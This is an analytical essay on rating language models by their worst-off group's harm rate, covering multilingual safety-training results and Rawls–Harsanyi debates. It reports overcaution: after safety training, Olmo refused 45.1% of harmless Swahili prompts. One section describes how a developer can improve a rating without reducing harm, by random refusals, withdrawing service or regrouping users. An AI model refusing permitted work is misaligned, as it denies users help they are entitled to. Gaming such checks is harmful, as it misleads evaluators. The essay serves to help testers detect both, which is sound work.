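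Their solution is to group people by which responses they choose, train a reward model for each group, and then train the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward of any group. They report that this outperformed existing methods on two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. However, choices between responses don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. If a developer added ten points to every reward in one group, the predicted choices would stay the same, but a different group might count as worst off. Harm rates avoid this problem if the definition of harm is the same for everyone.

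*FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a later method by Ramesh and colleagues that raises the weights of groups with high past losses and adjusts for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty instead of grouping people, so its worst-off group is a set of hard problems.

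### Multilingual safety training

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from safety training in many languages. In the studies below, researchers add training data in more languages or transfer safe behaviour from English, then measure the results in each language. They don't raise the weight of whichever language is currently worst. They mostly count how often a model complies with harmful requests. This isn't the same as harm to the speakers of a language, but it shows whether the training works in the languages that models handle badly.

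Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several small open models on harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages and tested them in 60. The table gives results for three of the models before and after training. The maths scores come from a standard set of school word problems.

| | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the worst language, before | 31.8% (Amharic) | 38.6% (Korean) | 30.9% (Nepali) |
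| Compliance in the worst language, after | 9.7% (Zulu) | 23.1% (Amharic) | 6.4% (Zulu) |
| Average compliance | 10.3% → 1.4% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 15.9% → 2.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.3% → 6.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Maths score | 63.3 → 51.4 | 83.0 → 76.2 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

English speakers lost no protection, since compliance in English also fell for all three models. But the training weakened other abilities, especially mathematics, and made Olmo refuse many more harmless prompts.

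Olmo's average hides a failure in Amharic. Its compliance rate fell to 2.8% in Korean but rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Olmo may have looked safe in Amharic at first because it couldn't write a usable answer. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests often mistake basic grammatical failure for safety in languages a model barely knows.

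The gains largely held on new data. The test prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts, and 16 of the test languages were absent from training. In those 16 languages, average compliance fell from 11–16% to 2–3.3%. But one of them, Zulu, ended up as the worst language for two of the three models.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English alone can leave it much more likely to comply with them in some other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) retrained two Llama models to refuse harmful requests after their tendency to refuse had been removed. After English-only training, the larger model (70 billion parameters) complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, its worst language. After training on equal amounts of data in 12 European languages, its highest rate was 1.5%,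 again in Slovenian, and it did no worse in English.

For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the highest rate was instead worse after training in all 12 languages (9.2%) than after English-only training (6.2%). The multilingual training also used 12 times as much data, so the larger model's improvement may come partly from the extra data.

A model's average failure rate can fall while the rate in its worst language rises. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, compared methods of training models in four languages and tested the models in ten. Standard fine-tuning on example answers lowered Qwen-3-8B's average failure rate from 21.7% to 17.1%. But its rate in Swahili, already the worst, rose from 94.9% to 96.2%, and in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%.

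Their own method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a harmful request in both English and another language, and is told to reason in English before it answers. The student sees only the non-English version and learns to match the teacher's output. This cut Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, although Swahili wasn't in the training data. The model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed the same or improved, so training a model to help the worst-off group doesn't always weaken its other abilities. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), which edits a model's weights directly, also reports its largest gains in low-resource languages, with general abilities largely intact.

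Qwen-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell only to 63.8% under the new method. Qin and colleagues count both invalid text and unsafe answers as failures. Of all the answers, 57.1% were invalid text and only 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but then couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili.

### Is the gain real?

The highest measured harm rate tends to be too high by chance, and choosing the best of many attempts adds a similar error. Marchenko and Somov studied this for changes to a model's prompt, which are cheaper than retraining. An automated search proposes many versions of the prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest accuracy for the worst-served group.

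For a model that detects toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This gain could easily be due to chance, because even if none of the 36 prompts were better than the original, the best of them would still appear to gain 2.7 points on average.

A rating based on the worst-off group can also err in the opposite direction, by missing most of a group's improvement. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the language with the lowest accuracy, by 6.1 points. Accuracy in German fell slightly and became the new lowest, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points.

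Four prompts produced statistically significant gains for the group that started worst off. When Marchenko and Somov tried these prompts on two other models, none of the gains held, and two of the prompts significantly reduced accuracy for the group they had helped on the first model. Chance can't plausibly explain changes as large as Olmo's in Korean. But a developer who reports an improvement of two or three points should compare it with the gain the search would find by chance, and test it again on each new model.

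### When helping one group costs another

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains when such losses are unavoidable. An algorithm that makes decisions about two groups can achieve a range of error-rate pairs with the information it has. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the pairs for which no other achievable pair has both lower error rates for the two groups and a smaller gap between them.

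The frontier's shape depends on which group has the lower error rate under each group's best algorithm. The information is group-balanced if each group has the lower error rate under its own best algorithm. It is group-skewed if one group has the higher error rate even under its own best algorithm. The table gives invented error rates for groups X and Y.

| | Best algorithm for X | Best algorithm for Y | Smallest gap |
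|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced | X 4%, Y 12% | X 12%, Y 4% | X 7%, Y 7% |
| Group-skewed | X 4%, Y 15% | X 6%, Y 12% | X 10%, Y 13% |

In the balanced case, a developer who minimizes the highest error rate chooses 7% for both groups. Compared with the algorithm that is best for X, this lowers Y's error rate by 5 points and raises X's by 3. In the skewed case, the developer chooses 6% for X and 12% for Y, because no algorithm gets Y below 12%. The gap could shrink only if both rates rose. Minimizing the highest rate never leads to this kind of levelling down.

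Training can help the worst-off group without harming the others if the current model isn't on the frontier, for example because it has had no safety training in that group's language. This is also possible if the algorithm can tell the groups apart and use the best rule for each. Liang and colleagues prove that when the other information is group-balanced, hiding people's group from the algorithm is worse for every designer, whatever weight they put on fairness. A chatbot can detect a prompt's language, which may be why multilingual training didn't make English less safe. But the languages share one model, so training for one can disrupt abilities needed for the others.

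A group-skewed case can arise when the data about one group are less accurate, for example when hospitals keep poorer records for low-income patients. Liang and colleagues found that one of the two healthcare datasets they examined was group-skewed and the other was borderline. Giving a group more weight in training can't supply missing information, so the only way to reduce its error rate further is to collect better data. Qwen's trouble with Swahili looks similar, since a model that can't write the language probably needs more Swahili text before more safety training will help.

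### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Some economists measure regret, which is how far a group falls short of the best outcome it could have had. A group whose high error rate is unavoidable therefore has zero regret. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, apply the corrected Atkinson index to regret, with an exponent that works like the harm exponent p.

One example is a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. It improved the job prospects of those with low socioeconomic status and worsened the prospects of the others. Suppose a policymaker can't take status into account, perhaps because the law forbids it, and can only choose what share of all the adolescents to mentor.

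| Share mentored | Regret, low status | Regret, higher status | Average regret | Index (p = 2) | Index (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With p = 1, the policymaker should mentor everyone, because that gives the lowest average regret. The best share to mentor falls to 88% with p = 2 and 82% with p = 3. When p is above 1, the policymaker should accept a small regret for one group to reduce a large one for the other.

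This may not be what people want from a measure that penalizes inequality. Mentoring fewer people hurts the low-status adolescents to protect the higher-status ones, who have more regret but aren't necessarily worse off. Kitagawa and colleagues acknowledge that groups can have equal welfare but very unequal regret, or equal regret but very unequal welfare. They recommend their method for policymakers who want to help each group reach its potential and avoid seriously hurting any of them. A rating based on regret would also let a developer excuse a high harm rate by arguing that nobody could do better for that group.

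### Better ratings without less harm

A developer can also improve the rating without making the model safer. The table shows three such methods applied to Model A, assuming that the groups have equal numbers of interactions and that the tester counts a refusal as harmless.

| What the developer does | Harm rates (%) | Worst-group rate | Equivalent harm rate (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 2, 3, 3, 10 | 10% | 5.02% |
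| Refuses half of group 5's prompts at random | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 5% | 3.19% |
| Withdraws the model from group 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3% | 2.55% |
| Merges groups 4 and 5 | 2, 2, 3, 6.5 | 6.5% | 3.85% |

A model that halves its harm rate by refusing more prompts of every kind gets the same score as one that halves it by refusing more harmful prompts only. Testers can tell the two apart by measuring how often the model refuses harmless prompts from each group. After the training by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's compliance with harmful requests in Swahili fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusals of harmless Swahili prompts rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Its refusals of harmless English prompts stayed at about 10%. Llama's compliance with harmful requests in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6%, while its refusals of harmless Swahili prompts hardly changed, from 5.8% to 5.6%.

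Olmo's over-blocking was a side effect, and the training data included harmless prompts meant to prevent it. The 45.1% figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But both models were tested on prompts from the same test set, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Withdrawing service gives the best score in the table, although group 5 now gets nothing from the model. The group's interactions drop sharply, or the group disappears from the next set of results. A partial withdrawal, such as blocking difficult topics in one language, shows up as a change in the topics of the group's remaining conversations. Users also leave for other reasons, so a fall in traffic warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the developer pushed them out.

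Merging groups doesn't change the harm rate over all interactions. It doesn't change the old groups' rates either, and a tester who still has the individual results can recalculate them.

Splitting groups into smaller ones can also hide a change. Marchenko and Somov took a test in which 17 of 22 prompts produced significant gains overall and randomly divided its examples into ten groups. None of the gains in the worst group's accuracy was significant, because each group had too few examples. A developer could make a deterioration equally hard to detect in the same way. A longer list of groups and wider margins of error would be signs of this.

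## Should the worst-off group decide the rating?

Model C is the obvious first choice in the running example, so the disagreement is over whether Model A or Model B comes second. Model A has a harm rate of 10% for group 5 and 2% or 3% for each of the others, while Model B has a rate of 5% for all five groups. If the worst-off group decides the rating, Model B comes second, even though four of the five groups do worse under it than under Model A.

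Philosophers and economists have argued about choices like this since the 1950s, usually when discussing incomes or life prospects. In the best-known dispute, John Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi defended using the average.

### Rawls and the difference principle

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if nobody knew who they would be in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they don't know their class, talents or even what they want from life, so they can't favour principles that suit themselves. Rawls calls this imaginary situation the original position.

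He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, which nobody could trade for economic gain. They would also require fair equality of opportunity, and would allow social and economic inequalities only if these bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle. Under this principle, entrepreneurs could have better prospects than unskilled workers, for example, only if reducing the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers worse off too.

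Part of the argument uses the maximin rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one gamble could lose $700 or win $1,200, and another could lose $500 or win $800, a person following the rule takes the second, whatever the odds. Rawls agrees that this is usually a poor way to decide. He thinks it becomes reasonable when a situation has three features, which the table compares with the choice between Models A and B.

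| What makes maximin reasonable | In the original position | In choosing between Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities | The veil hides them | Testers usually know roughly how large each group is |
| People care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Rawls's principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum | Depends on whether a fall from 5% to 2% matters |
| The other options could end intolerably | Other principles might permit serfdom | Depends on whether a 10% harm rate is intolerable |

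For a chatbot, the last two features tend not to occur together. If the harm is dangerous medical advice, a rate of 10% is intolerable, but people also care a lot about the difference between 5% and 2%. If the harm is a rude reply, they may not care about that difference, but they could tolerate 10% too. Both features are present only when something important changes between 5% and 10%, as with a translation tool that is usable at an error rate of 5% but useless at 10%.

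The difference principle doesn't depend on the maximin rule, however. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls them "two very different things" and defends the principle without the rule. One of his reasons in *A Theory of Justice* is reciprocity. Talented or lucky people already benefit from their good fortune, and a society that also valued their further gains for their own sake would favour them twice.

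Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's later version of this argument uses an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark. Model B can serve as the benchmark here because its harm rate is the same for every group. Compared with Model B, Model C lowers every group's harm rate, so all five groups have a reason to accept its inequality. Model A helps four groups but doubles group 5's harm rate relative to Model B, so group 5 has no such reason to accept it.

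This is probably the best Rawlsian argument for Model B, because it doesn't require anyone to be afraid of risk. But it depends on starting from equality. If people already use Model A, switching to Model B makes four of the five groups worse off, and those groups could ask why an equal division that never existed should be the benchmark.

### Breaking ties with the next worst-off group

Under maximin, Model A's score stays the same if the harm rates of groups 1 to 4 rise to 9%. Rawls, citing the economist Amartya Sen, describes a refinement, called leximin by economists, that avoids this. If two options are equally good for the worst-off, we compare them by the second worst-off, and so on. The original Model A ranks higher under leximin because its second-highest harm rate is 3% instead of 9%.

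Rawls didn't expect to need the refinement, because he thought large gains for better-off people would nearly always offer some way to help the worst-off too. Leximin also has two practical drawbacks for a fairness rating. It only ranks models, and no formula for a single score can reproduce its ranking in every case. Measured harm rates also rarely tie exactly, so the tie-breaker would seldom apply.

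A tester might therefore treat rates within one percentage point of each other as tied, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose three models each serve two groups.

| | Higher harm rate | Lower harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Model Y | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Model Z | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Models X and Y tie on the higher harm rate, so Model Y ranks above Model X because it does better on the lower rate. Model Z ranks above Model Y for the same reason. But Model X ranks above Model Z, because their higher rates are 1.6 points apart, which is too far to count as a tie.

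Leximin also doesn't solve the main problem with maximin. Both rules rank a model with a 9.9% harm rate for every group above Model A, where Group 5's rate is 10%. Group 5's harm rate is only 0.1 percentage points lower than in Model A, while the other groups' rates are each about 7 or 8 points higher. With equal group weights, the 9.9% model has a lower equivalent harm rate than Model A only if the harm exponent p is above about 160.

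### Harsanyi's impartial chooser

Harsanyi (1975) uses cases like this to argue against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. A follower of maximin has to take the New York job, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

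He thinks the difference principle has equally unacceptable results. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. It would also require funding a very expensive treatment that slightly helped one person with a severe intellectual disability, no matter how many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

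Harsanyi proposes a different impartial chooser, who assumes an equal chance of becoming each person in society and maximizes expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Because the chances are equal, this chooser always picks the society with the highest average utility. Harsanyi published a version of this idea in 1953, before Rawls wrote about his own.

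The argument is unusually direct for harm rates. If the five groups are equally large, the chooser's risk of harm in a single interaction is the average rate, 4% under Model A and 5% under Model B. A dangerous answer does the same damage whichever group the chooser lands in, so even a very cautious person should pick Model A. To prefer Model B, the chooser would have to believe that the chance of landing in group 5 was more than one in three, instead of one in five.

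This is a problem for the thought experiment that Sheriff and Maguire use to justify the equivalent harm rate, because caution alone is no reason to accept a higher average harm rate. There could be a reason if repeated harms do extra damage, but repeated use alone isn't enough. If everyone uses the model ten times and the interactions are independent, 31% of people suffer at least one harm under Model A and 40% under Model B.

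Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning any probabilities, equal or otherwise. Harsanyi replies that they can't avoid using them, because someone who follows maximin acts as if landing in the worst position were almost certain, even if they never think about probabilities. A person maximizing expected utility would have to be nearly 99% sure of landing in group 5 to choose the 9.9% model over Model A.

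Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is really about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Harsanyi's model expresses an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one total, while Rawls's expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. On this reading, someone who sides with Rawls sees group 5 as separate people rather than an unlucky result in a lottery, and thinks the developer needs a justification that those people could accept.

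One way to apply that idea is to compare individual complaints and choose the model whose largest complaint is smaller. Someone in group 5 can complain that their harm rate is 5 points higher under Model A than under Model B. The largest complaint about Model B comes from people in groups 1 and 2, whose rate is 3 points higher than under Model A, so the test favors Model B. But the same test favors Model A over the 9.9% model, because group 5's complaint about Model A would be only 0.1 points, while other groups' complaints about the 9.9% model would reach 7.9 points. Concern for each individual can therefore support Model B without supporting maximin in general.

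### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, describes a view between the average and maximin, which he calls the Priority View. He discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can either give one child a greater benefit or help the other child, who is worse off. Parfit explains that only the size of the benefit matters to a utilitarian. People who would favour the worse-off child may want the children to be more equal, or they may hold the Priority View, that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

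Parfit defends this second idea, priority. On this view, a benefit matters less morally the better off its recipient is, regardless of what other people have. Priority has much of the appeal of equality but doesn't imply that levelling down is in any way an improvement.

The equivalent harm rate has the same structure when p is finite and above 1, because the worst-off group gets extra weight but enough harm to other groups can outweigh it. Someone who holds this view can prefer either Model A or Model B, depending on p, and can reject the 9.9% model. Neither the view nor surveys of people's aversion to inequality settle which p is right. The view also concerns how well off people are overall, and a single product's harm rate may be very weak evidence of that.

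Sufficiency is the view that inequality doesn't matter in itself as long as everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in 1987. For a fairness rating, it implies a harm rate that no group may exceed. With a limit of 6%, Model A fails and the other two pass.

A ceiling alone often can't rank the models. All three pass with a ceiling of 12%, and both A and B fail with a ceiling of 4%. Model A then does better on the number of failing groups (one against five), but Model B does better on the total excess over the ceiling (5 points against 6).

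One solution is to set a ceiling on every group's harm rate and choose the model with the lowest average rate among those that pass. Model B then ranks above Model A if the ceiling is at least 5% but below 10%, and Model A ranks higher if the ceiling is 10% or more. People may find it easier to discuss how much harm is too much for any group than to discuss exponents. But a tiny change in a group's rate at the ceiling can reverse the ranking, while a rise from 1% to just under the ceiling affects only the average.

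Rawls came to accept a similar rule as a reasonable alternative to his difference principle, though he still preferred his own. In a new introduction to *Political Liberalism* in the 1990s, he allowed that a reasonable conception of justice could instead guarantee everyone a minimum and improve general welfare above it.

The table compares the positions. It assumes five equally weighted groups.

| Position | Second place, after Model C | Is 9.9% for everyone better than Model A? |
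|---|---|---|
| Maximin or leximin | B | Yes |
| Average harm | A | No |
| Priority (finite p above 1) | A if p is below 1.98, B if it is higher | Only if p is above about 160 |
| Smallest maximum complaint | B | No |
| Ceiling, then average | B with a ceiling from 5% to just under 10%, A with a higher one | Only with a ceiling from 9.9% to just under 10% |

### Does Rawls support a worst-group rating?

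Researchers who score a model by its worst-off group often call the method Rawlsian, but Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, markets and property system, and the family. These institutions affect people from birth and are hard to opt out of. Rawls warns that the principles may not suit private associations, although he hopes a modified theory would help with other questions.

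Rawls's difference principle also concerns people's expected share of "primary goods" over their lives, not harm rates. Primary goods are things everyone needs whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. A chatbot's mistakes could affect someone's income or opportunities, but for most people they would be one small influence among many.

Rawls's least advantaged group is also much broader than a typical group in a fairness test. He suggests including everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He considers race and sex separately when a society assigns basic rights unequally on those grounds. But he doesn't treat dairy farmers and wheat farmers as separate groups, because a theory couldn't assess so many competing claims. He accepts that a just policy such as free trade may hurt workers in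 a particular industry.

A model's worst-off group may therefore be well off in society. Suppose group 5 speaks the language of a small, rich country and group 1 is the poorest of the five. Model B ranks higher under maximin applied to harm rates. But group 1's harm rate is 2% under Model A and 5% under Model B, so someone who cares most about society's least advantaged should prefer Model A.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives another reason to look beyond one product. People might find it merely irrational if a single employer rejected all left-handed applicants, but if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere, handedness would start to matter the way race and gender do. One chatbot's harm rate can't show whether its worst-off group faces such widespread disadvantage.

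Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, complains that economists treat the difference principle as the essence of Rawls's theory and use it to judge how fairly resources are allocated. The same complaint applies to a fairness score that borrows Rawls's focus on the worst-off but leaves out basic liberties, fair opportunity and the choice behind the veil of ignorance.

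Some philosophers nevertheless apply principles of distributive justice to algorithms. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats error rates as something a planner distributes among groups, much like money. He presents maximin, which he labels "prioritarian", alongside the utilitarian sum, equality, desert and libertarian entitlement. He doesn't argue that maximin is the right choice or claim Rawls's authority for it. In his view, whether a model is fair always depends on a normative principle that the developer has to choose and defend.

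Leben's main example is an invented parole algorithm. It labels as high risk 10 of the 60 Black prisoners who wouldn't reoffend (17%) and 30 of the 310 white prisoners who wouldn't reoffend (10%), so Black prisoners are worse off by this measure. Leben also assigns values to the outcomes. Release is worth 100 units to a prisoner, and detention is worth −100, or −200 if the prisoner wouldn't reoffend. By these values, the average prisoner in each group loses exactly 5 units, so neither group is worse off. Someone therefore has to decide which rates or outcomes to compare before applying maximin.

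A more ambitious reply to the worry about scope is that AI is becoming part of the basic structure. Risk-assessment algorithms already influence who gets bail or parole, and police forces use predictions to deploy officers. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, scholars disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. Some include only those with legal power to coerce people, which excludes private companies. Others include any institution whose effects are profound enough. A chatbot that many people depend on for medical or legal advice might qualify under the broader definition, but one that recommends films wouldn't.

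Rawls answered Harsanyi by limiting the scope of maximin, so anyone who applies it to a single product can't use that answer. In 1974 he called it "a macro not a micro principle", which isn't meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi found this defence "singularly inept". He replied that the case of the two patients becomes a large-scale one if a country has to decide which of several hundred thousand patients get priority, and asked whether Rawls seriously believed that morality changes above a certain number of people.

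Rawls has a better answer in *A Theory of Justice*, where he considers the objection that, under his rule, a billion dollars for the rich could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that real institutions don't offer such choices. In a competitive society with equal liberties and fair opportunity, he expects changes that help the least advantaged to help most other people too. We can't assume the same of AI models, whether or not it is true of economies. Training a model for its worst-off group has sometimes left other users almost no worse off, and has sometimes seriously weakened the model's other abilities.

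### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both make claims about what people would choose without knowing their own position, and researchers have tried to create this situation in the laboratory. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the best-known series of experiments. *Rawls Part III* (2003), a blog post about their work, describes how they taught groups of five undergraduates several principles for distributing income, including Rawls's, and then required each group to agree unanimously on one.

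Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, rather than follow Rawls's principle or maximise the average alone. A guaranteed minimum income corresponds to a ceiling on harm. According to *Rawls Part III*, people in such experiments and surveys consistently favour redistribution, but never as much as Rawls wanted.

Later experiments also found few strict followers of Rawls. Teng, Yang and Wang report that 13.7% of participants in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch behaved as the difference principle requires, as did 9% of those in a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues.

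Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea on principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest.

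Participants chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richest fields, or help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some chose before they learned which field they had, and the rest already knew.

People behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the two largest, with about 890 people each, the odds of this choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as for people who knew their field. For example, if half the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so. In the two smaller studies that found an effect, the odds were 9.3 and 4.5 times as high, but these estimates are much less certain.

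Weidinger and colleagues then gave people a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again, though some now stood to lose by it. In one of the large studies, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil stuck with that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, 29% of those who had been behind the veil and 33% of the others kept that choice when it no longer benefited them.

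Concern about fairness predicted people's choices far better than their attitudes to risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while willingness to take risks accounted for 6.5%. This seems to support Rawls's claim that the case for the worst-off doesn't depend on extreme caution. But people explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to call the choice fair.

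The wording of the options also mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results, the veil had no statistically significant effect among 235 participants, about as many as in the study that found the largest effect. The researchers suggest that people may need a description in words before they think about fairness. Alternatively, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may itself have prompted some participants.

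These results don't show that people want maximin. Participants had only two options, and both a strict follower of Rawls and someone with moderate concern for the disadvantaged would choose to help them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total, the type of rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. The game also distributed small gains instead of harms. And people who know a random draw will assign them one of four fields can work out the odds, so their situation is closer to Harsanyi's version of the veil than to Rawls's.

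### Two practical arguments

Some people who doubt maximin as a moral principle might still want to base the rating on the worst-group rate because it is easy to explain. Anyone can understand that no tested group had a harm rate above 5%, but an equivalent harm rate of 5.02% at p = 2 takes much longer to explain.

Harsanyi admits that maximin has practical uses, for example in studies of income tax. An economist who uses it can compare people in less detail, without knowing exactly how much an extra dollar is worth to each of them. A tester who uses the worst-group rate doesn't have to decide whether a 10% harm rate is twice or four times as bad as a 5% rate, because the ranking is the same either way. The tester still has to choose the groups, and chance tends to inflate the highest measured rate.

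The worst-group rate also helps developers find failures they could miss in an average. In the earlier example with unequal groups, a developer who sees only Model A's average of 2.44% may never discover that one user group has a rate of 10%.

Both arguments are good reasons to publish the worst-group rate, but a tester can do that without ranking models by it. Neither shows that harm to the other groups should have no effect on the ranking. A defender of the worst-group rating might reply that developers work to improve the headline score and ignore everything else. That may be true, but the case for the rating would then depend on how companies behave rather than on Rawls.

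### Severe harm, mild harm and very small groups

Harsanyi's argument is persuasive when the harm is severe. Suppose each harmful response causes a serious injury, and each of the five groups has 1,000 interactions. Model A causes 200 injuries in total and Model B causes 250. Choosing Model B prevents 50 injuries in group 5 but causes 100 more in the other groups.

The Priority View doesn't clearly favour Model B. A seriously injured person in group 1 is as badly off as one in group 5, so someone who gives priority to the people who end up worst off will want the fewest injuries. Group 5's higher risk is a reason to give it more weight only for someone who gives priority to people at high risk, before anyone knows who will be injured. If people in group 5 are also poorer or have less access to doctors, the same advice would do them more damage, which would be a reason to count their injuries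 as worse whatever their group's injury rate.

The case for a ceiling is much stronger for severe harm. Nobody should have to accept a 10% or even a 5% risk of serious injury from a chatbot, so a reasonable ceiling would rule out both models. Among models that are safe enough for every group, the one that injures the fewest people seems best.

Rawls's conditions for maximin don't apply to mild harms such as condescending replies, because a 10% rate is unpleasant but not intolerable. A pattern of such replies can still matter, even though no single one matters much. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a theory that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people and lowers their standing in society. A group that already gets condescending treatment from employers and officials has a stronger complaint about a condescending chatbot than a group that gets it nowhere else. This is a reason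 to give extra weight to groups that face disadvantages throughout society, which may not be the groups with the highest harm rate in the test.

Rudeness is one of the few harms where equality has some appeal of its own, because a chatbot that is equally rude to everyone doesn't mark any group as inferior. But few people would want a developer to make a chatbot ruder to everyone else just to make the rudeness equal.

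Very small groups are the hardest case for maximin. If group 5 makes up 2% of users, choosing Model B over Model A prevents 1,000 harms in that group per million interactions and adds 26,600 in the other groups. If group 5 made up only 0.01% of users and the other groups kept their relative sizes, Model B would prevent 5 harms and add about 27,000. Maximin ranks Model B higher in both cases. Rawls's theory offers little support for applying maximin to such small groups, since he deliberately avoided judging a society from the position of every small group.

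The argument from individual complaints still holds, because it doesn't count how many people have each complaint. A person's claim to safe answers is no weaker because few others speak their language. A ceiling protects small groups for the same reason. But a developer can usually do more than choose between Models A and B. Fixing the failure, or warning those affected that the model is unreliable for them, would often help a very small group more than giving everyone a model that does twice as much harm overall.

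## Designing and checking a fairness rating

After measuring every group's harm rate, a tester has to decide what to publish. The table applies four possible rules to Models A, B and C, with equal group weights.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group alone | 10% | 5% | 3% | C, B, A |
| Equivalent harm rate (p = 2) | 5.02% | 5.00% | 2.50% | C, B, A |
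| Average, with a ceiling of 6% for any group | Fails | 5.0% | 2.3% | C, B (A rejected) |
| Separate figures (average and highest rate) | 4% and 10% | 5% and 5% | 2.3% and 3% | C first, A and B unranked |

Model C comes first under every rule. The rules differ on Model A, which almost ties for second place at p = 2 but fails under the ceiling. The separate figures don't rank Models A and B against each other, because each model is better on one figure.

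### Which rule suits which purpose

People choosing a product often know who will use it, but the tester doesn't. Suppose a clinic whose patients all belong to group 1 is choosing between Models A and B. Their harm rate is 2% under Model A and 5% under Model B, so the clinic should take Model A, even though Model B ranks higher under the first three rules. Separate figures are best for making this kind of choice, provided they include the rate for every group. A buyer with a mixture of users can then weight the rates to match. However, a developer can also advertise whichever figure looks best.

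A company or regulator deciding whether to approve a release needs a yes or a no, and a ceiling on each group's harm rate provides one. A limit on the equivalent harm rate would be riskier. If that limit were 5.5% at p = 2, Model A would pass despite a 10% harm rate for group 5. The tester should set the ceiling before seeing any results.

The equivalent harm rate works better than either for tracking progress. If the developer of Model A lowers group 5's rate from 10% to 8%, the equivalent harm rate at p = 2 falls from 5.02% to 4.24%. If the developer instead lowers groups 3 and 4 from 3% to 2%, the equivalent harm rate falls to 4.82%, but the worst-group rate stays at 10% and Model A still fails the ceiling. Comparisons over time are valid only if the tester keeps the same p, groups, weights, prompts and judge.

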